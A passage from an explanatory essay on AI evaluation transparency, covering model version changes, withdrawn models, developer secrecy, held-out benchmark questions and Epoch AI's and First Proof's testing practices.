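A developer can also replace the model behind a product name without changing the name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time, and the June version 51%, about what guessing would give. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

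The study mostly showed that GPT-4's behavior had changed, though many people took it as proof that the model had become less capable. The first draft tested only prime numbers, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% because the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Many of the June version's programs failed only because it had started putting formatting marks around them. Even so, the same test would have given very different scores in March and June.

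Once a company withdraws a model, nobody else can retest it. Jones and Bergen couldn't include GPT-4.5 in their fifteen-minute Turing test because OpenAI had withdrawn it, so it's now impossible to find out whether it would have kept its 73% win rate in longer games. Anyone with enough hardware can still download the LLaMa model and repeat its games. Jones and Bergen also published their prompts and the full transcripts of the five-minute games, which later let other researchers check whether software would have detected GPT-4.5.

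### Why developers keep things secret

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The competitive reason is plausible, because choosing and cleaning training data is expensive and a rival with a full description could skip much of the work. A detailed list of the data could also help people suing over copyright, though developers don't usually mention this.

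The safety argument is strongest for dangerous abilities. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on it without the safeguards in the version on sale. That version refuses to write such attacks, so ordinary customers can't repeat the test, and there are good reasons not to let them. But neither competition nor safety seems to explain leaving out the number of questions in a hallucination test.

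Secrecy about the questions themselves is different because it protects the test. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing questions makes a benchmark less valid, while publishing procedures makes it more so. They would keep the current questions secret, open the procedures to inspection, and have an independent body oversee both. They also want much more spending on expert question-writers. (Their evidence on what such experts cost comes from micro1, a company that supplies them.)

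### What outside testers can check

A third party keeps FrontierMath's held-out problems to itself, but, as with GSM1k, the questions still reach whichever company runs the model. To keep them secure, Epoch AI tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, instead of DeepSeek. Fireworks' service failed so often that Epoch AI resorted to a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise.

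Independent runs stop a developer from choosing its best result, but the tester's conditions can also be wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because they kept running out. In its July 2025 run, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, or one problem out of 48, but network errors affected eight problems, which Epoch AI generally marked as wrong. xAI paid for the run, but this seems to have had little influence, since Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result.

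Fixed versions and saved answers make mistakes easier to repair. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had kept. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI had to run the better models on it again, which would have been impossible if their developers had withdrawn them. Epoch AI also plans to tie every result to the exact version of the code that produced it. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI began reviewing the quality of other groups' benchmarks in October 2026.

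Publishing a model's answers lets readers look for grading errors and signs of memorisation, but it also makes the questions public. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using each question only once. First Proof (2026) did this in October, testing five AI systems on ten new problems from research mathematics. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and the organisers then published the problems, solutions, referees' reports, costs and logs.

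GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, the difference could be luck, but readers know that the second result cost about 50 times as much. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 would have caused much less confusion if OpenAI had published the cost with it.
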